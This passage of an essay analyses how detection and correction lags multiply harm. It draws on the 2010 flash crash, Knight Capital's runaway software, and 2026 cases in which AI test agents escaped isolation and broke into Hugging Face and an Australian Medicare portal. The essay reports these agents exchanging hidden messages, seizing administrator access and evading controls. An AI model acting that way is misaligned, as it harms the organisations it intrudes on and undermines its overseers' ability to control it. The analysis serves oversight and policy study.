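In Argentina, people outside the government recognised the tampering within weeks (the detection lag), but correcting the figures took almost nine more years (the correction lag). A third delay, the disclosure lag, runs from recognition until those affected or the public hear about the problem. This lag usually ends before the correction is complete, so the total delay is the detection lag plus the correction lag.

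Tempo is the rate at which people or machines take consequential decisions using an indicator. In a simple model, the harm done before correction is

harm per decision × decisions per day × total lag in days.

Suppose a bank bases its lending decisions partly on a regional income figure that somebody has inflated, and so loses an extra €500 on each loan. Its staff make 20 loans a day. Nobody recognises the tampering for 60 days, and the bank needs another 30 days to change its lending rules. The false figure costs the bank 500 × 20 × 90, or €900,000. If an AI system makes 2,000 loans a day, the same 90-day delay costs €90 million. To keep the loss to €900,000, the bank would have to find and fix the problem within about 22 hours.

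AI watchers could shorten the detection lag, but they would help less with correction, which may require a court ruling or a new contract. If they cut the bank's detection lag from 60 days to one, the total lag would fall only from 90 days to 31. That would remove about two thirds of the harm, too little to offset a hundredfold increase in the pace of decisions.

The formula assumes a steady tempo. If activity doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold during a twelve-month lag, and the total harm would be about 3.4 times what it would be at the starting rate. Because most of that harm would come near the end, shortening the lag from twelve months to eight would prevent 57 per cent of it, compared with a third at a steady tempo.

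Reversibility matters as much as the speed of detection. If the bank can fully undo nine in ten of its bad decisions once it learns the truth, the lasting harm is a tenth of what the formula gives, the same as if the lag were a tenth as long. But the chance to undo a decision often expires. A bank can withdraw a loan offer the day it is made, but not after the borrower has spent the money. For a decision that nobody can undo, such as firing a missile because of a false radar reading, even a one-minute lag may be too long.

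### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets have long had to deal with machines that act faster than people can investigate. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the regulators of American futures and share trading, describes one example. On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about European debt. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. they fell more than 5 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Most securities stayed within 10 per cent of their price at 2:40, but a few traded for as little as one cent. For a few minutes, some share prices were almost no guide to what the companies were worth, even though nobody had falsified an official statistic.

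Software paused trading before anyone understood the fall. Much of the trading was in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if a price drops to a certain level, and each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. Software at CME Group's futures exchange checked for such chain reactions. At 2:45:28 it detected that the latest trade was about to start one that would move the price outside a set range, so it paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price rose.

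CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to enter new orders and change or cancel old ones. The company has an interest in praising its own software, and prices might have recovered anyway. But CME Group points out that the futures stopped falling at the pause, while shares, which had no such mechanism, kept falling.

Explaining the crash took far longer. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* gives the dates of the official reports.

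| Response | Time after the crash |
|---|---|
| Automatic pause in futures trading | during the crash |
| Preliminary report, with several hypotheses | 12 days |
| Main report | almost 5 months |
| Recommendations for new rules | 9 months |
| Charges against a trader accused of contributing | almost 5 years |

The regulators explained in their preliminary report why the work was slow. Trades took microseconds, but exchanges and firms kept their records in different forms, and staff could not fully automate collecting them. A few hours of trading had produced hundreds of millions of data points.

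The argument continued even after the main report, which drew attention to one investor's sale of 75,000 futures contracts. CME Group replied the next day that the investor had accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the three and a half minutes before the price reached its lowest point, and had done more than half of its trading while the market was rising.

In April 2015 the regulator accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, of contributing to the crash by using a program to display several very large orders to sell (CFTC, 2015). The program allegedly ran for more than two hours before the crash, kept the orders far enough from the current price that nobody would accept them, and cancelled the vast majority. Traders treat the list of waiting orders as a sign of how much others want to sell, so if the accusation was right, Sarao was tampering with an indicator.

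According to the complaint, Sarao used the program on more than 400 trading days between April 2010 and April 2015. The pause may have ended the crash, but it did not stop this alleged cause, which continued for almost five more years in a market that records every order. DW's *'Flash Crash' trader fights extradition* (2015) reports that an anonymous tip led the authorities to him. Tips from insiders also expose many corporate frauds.

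### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A company without an automatic halt can lose a lot of money before people react. On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital made a mistake while installing new software and activated an old, defective function. The software no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to SEC (2013). Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. If the losses built up at a steady rate, stopping the software after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million.

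Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. Nobody acted on them that day, perhaps partly because Knight had not designed the messages as alarms. The company could therefore have detected the error before the harm began.

The SEC also criticised Knight for failing to compare the orders leaving its software with the orders going in. The mismatch would have been very easy to detect, since almost 19,000 orders went out for every one that came in. A rule that stopped trading when the ratio passed 100 to 1 would have worked without anyone knowing which piece of code was at fault. People could then have taken as long as they needed to understand that code and decide who was responsible for it. The SEC, for example, announced its charges more than 14 months later.

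### What a halt can do

CME Group's pause and the check that Knight lacked both depend on a simple quantity crossing a limit. A halt can shorten the lag so much because a machine can detect that crossing without waiting for people to understand the problem.

American regulators wanted more trading halts even before they could explain the flash crash. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for "deep breath mechanisms" to give markets time to recover. Market participants in Euromoney's *Markets* objected that halts would not fix the problem, and one predicted another crash. Both views can be right, because a halt limits the damage from each crash without preventing the next. SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* describes later rules that blocked trades too far above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes.

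The exchanges also reversed some of the damage by cancelling trades at prices 60 per cent or more away from those at 2:40 p.m. Someone who had sold shares at half their earlier price still bore the loss. A fixed limit like this is quick to apply because nobody has to decide which trades were reasonable, but it leaves out people whose losses fall just short of it.

Halts can also move a problem elsewhere. During the crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges kept trading at full speed and received orders that might have waited. Some people thought this made prices fall further, others thought the slowdown had helped, and the preliminary report did not settle the question. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee later concluded that CME Group's five-second pause had worked well but might be too short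 after a major news event.

A similar rule could apply to public statistics. For example, a bond contract could require that if official inflation stayed more than five points below an independent index for three months, the disputed part of each payment would go into a separate account until an auditor had investigated. In Argentina, where the gap was well over five points, this rule would have taken effect years before any court decided who had falsified the figures. However, the government would have had to accept the rule when it sold the bonds, and bondholders would have had a reason to tamper with the independent index.

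### AI agents in other organisations' systems

In 2026, AI companies discovered that their own agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The published accounts do not describe any falsified aggregates, but they give dates for when the intrusions happened, when people recognised them, and when those people told the victims.

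In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they found a way out. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site lets developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents expected to find material there that would help them with the test.

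Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, so it had recognised the attack within five days. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about agents' activity inside its own systems and began to investigate. The following day its staff found Hugging Face passwords or similar credentials in files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and when they compared it they found that they were probably investigating the same attack.

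The second case began earlier but was discovered later. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament. The team found it while searching through billions of past agent runs, a review that OpenAI began because of the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Without the first discovery, OpenAI might have found the Medicare intrusion much later or never.

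The table measures all the lags from the point at which OpenAI recognised what its agents had done.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion began | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI recognised it | 20 July | by 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Main correction | 25 July, when OpenAI stopped all use of the main model involved | 15 September, when officials took the portal offline |
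| Detection lag | 9 days | up to 54 days |
| Disclosure lag | less than a day | at least 29 days |
| Correction lag | 5 days | at least 34 days |
| Total lag | 14 days | 88 days |

On 21 July, OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The Australian government heard about the Medicare intrusion 83 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first read the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They took until 15 September to confirm the weakness and shut down the portal. The prime minister's office heard about it four days later.

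OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, because the agents' visits to three other Australian government websites appear to have been normal. But OpenAI could have warned the agency while still checking.

Of these incidents, the Medicare case is the closest to tampering with an official figure. The agent created a small test file on a server that publishes government statistics. OpenAI and the Australian authorities found no evidence that it had changed or deleted any data, and it may not have been able to change the published totals. If it had changed a total, Services Australia would have had no warning of an intruder for almost three months. A researcher who had downloaded the affected table before June might still have noticed the change.

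Anthropic and Google had similar cases. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered outside organisations' systems in tests going back to April. According to bzh.life's Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test in May, and Google confirmed this in September. In both cases, at least three months passed between the first intrusion and the public announcement. That delay includes both detection and disclosure, so we can't tell from it which took longer.

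False statistics might take longer to discover than an intrusion, because a false total can look like any other number, while an intrusion leaves records of unauthorised activity. But they might also be discovered sooner, because far more people look at inflation figures than at the records of a statistics server. The OpenAI agents were also trying to complete tasks they had been given, and agents trying to deceive people might have hidden their activity better.

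### Early warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI could have learned about the danger before the Hugging Face attack. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission and were leaving messages for one another in a system meant for distributing software. An internal team noticed some of this around then, eight weeks before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the same kind of security test, but decided they didn't need to stop it. A second alarm on 5 July led them to discover that agents had gained administrator powers over the software system. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some of the signs could have prompted an earlier response.

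*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters article by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, reports other possible warnings. Sources described notes with instructions for agents on how to escape OpenAI's controls, and one source mentioned earlier tests in which monitoring systems had become disconnected. The reporters could not establish whether these events were related to the attack. OpenAI said the article contained several inaccuracies but did not identify any when asked.

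As at Knight Capital, part of the problem was that people received warnings but did not recognise how serious they were, so more alarms would not necessarily have helped. Investigators later recovered about 17,600 agent actions from roughly four and a half days of the attack, or about 160 an hour. At one minute per action, one person would have needed more than seven working weeks to read them all.

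Software could have read them faster. OpenAI says the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, but it had turned them off in these tests to find out what the models could do. This is the company's own judgement, made after it knew what to look for. If it is right, OpenAI had a way to detect the attack quickly but wasn't using it on the agents most likely to cause one. A monitor that warned people without blocking the agents might have preserved much of the test's value.

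OpenAI's first pause was also too short. On 5 July it took the compromised software offline, and over two days it closed the routes the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents found another route to the internet. The incident-response managers did not yet understand how important the agents' messages to one another were. CME Group's five-second pause could work because buyers only needed time to return. OpenAI's problem remained after its pause because the agents still had the same abilities and impossible tasks.

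Correction also involved more than stopping the agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found digital keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI then blocked the test completely, rebuilt affected systems, and stopped training and using the research model that had carried out most of the attack. Stopping the model gave staff time to investigate while it could take no further actions. OpenAI planned to restart work one project at a time, under new restrictions.

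### Slow institutions and pressure to move quickly

Governments make decisions much more slowly than futures markets do, which is one reason to think detection can keep up. Most countries publish inflation monthly, central banks set interest rates several times a year, and parliaments usually approve one main budget a year. Using AI wouldn't oblige a central bank to meet more often, so a false inflation figure exposed within four weeks may still have influenced only one interest rate decision.

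This argument works best when a few people make decisions on a fixed timetable. But a monthly figure can also influence decisions that machines make every second. If a lender's software used one false figure for 2,000 loans a day, it would affect 60,000 loans before the next month's figure appeared. As people and machines use a figure more often, more decisions rely on it, even if the statistics office works as before.

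Slow institutions also take longer to correct mistakes. Replacing LIBOR took more than a decade, while new payments continued to depend on it. In the lag model, halving the number of decisions per day brings no benefit if it also doubles the number of days before correction.

Organisations can instead slow the pace of AI decisions. A bank could let a new AI system handle 1 per cent of its loans for the first three months. In the earlier example, this would reduce the cost of a false income figure from €90 million to €900,000, as long as the bank discovered the problem in that time. A staged rollout is much less useful if the problem appears only later. A tamperer could wait until the system was handling most loans, or an AI system might misbehave only once it predicted it would succeed.

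Competition makes both pauses and staged rollouts harder to maintain. If one bank takes three days to check an application and its rival answers in three seconds, borrowers may choose the rival even if its system is less reliable. Countries face the same pressure in Christiano's 2021 story, where one that shuts down its machines while others keep theirs running falls behind militarily.

Common rules can reduce this disadvantage. After the flash crash, CME Group urged regulators to require other markets to adopt trading pauses like its own. It had a commercial interest in rivals following the same rules, but the proposal would also have made it harder for traders to avoid a pause by switching exchanges. American regulators could impose such rules on every exchange in the country, but no regulator has that power over all the world's AI developers or every business that uses their systems. An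 organisation that slows down on its own therefore still risks losing business to one that does not.
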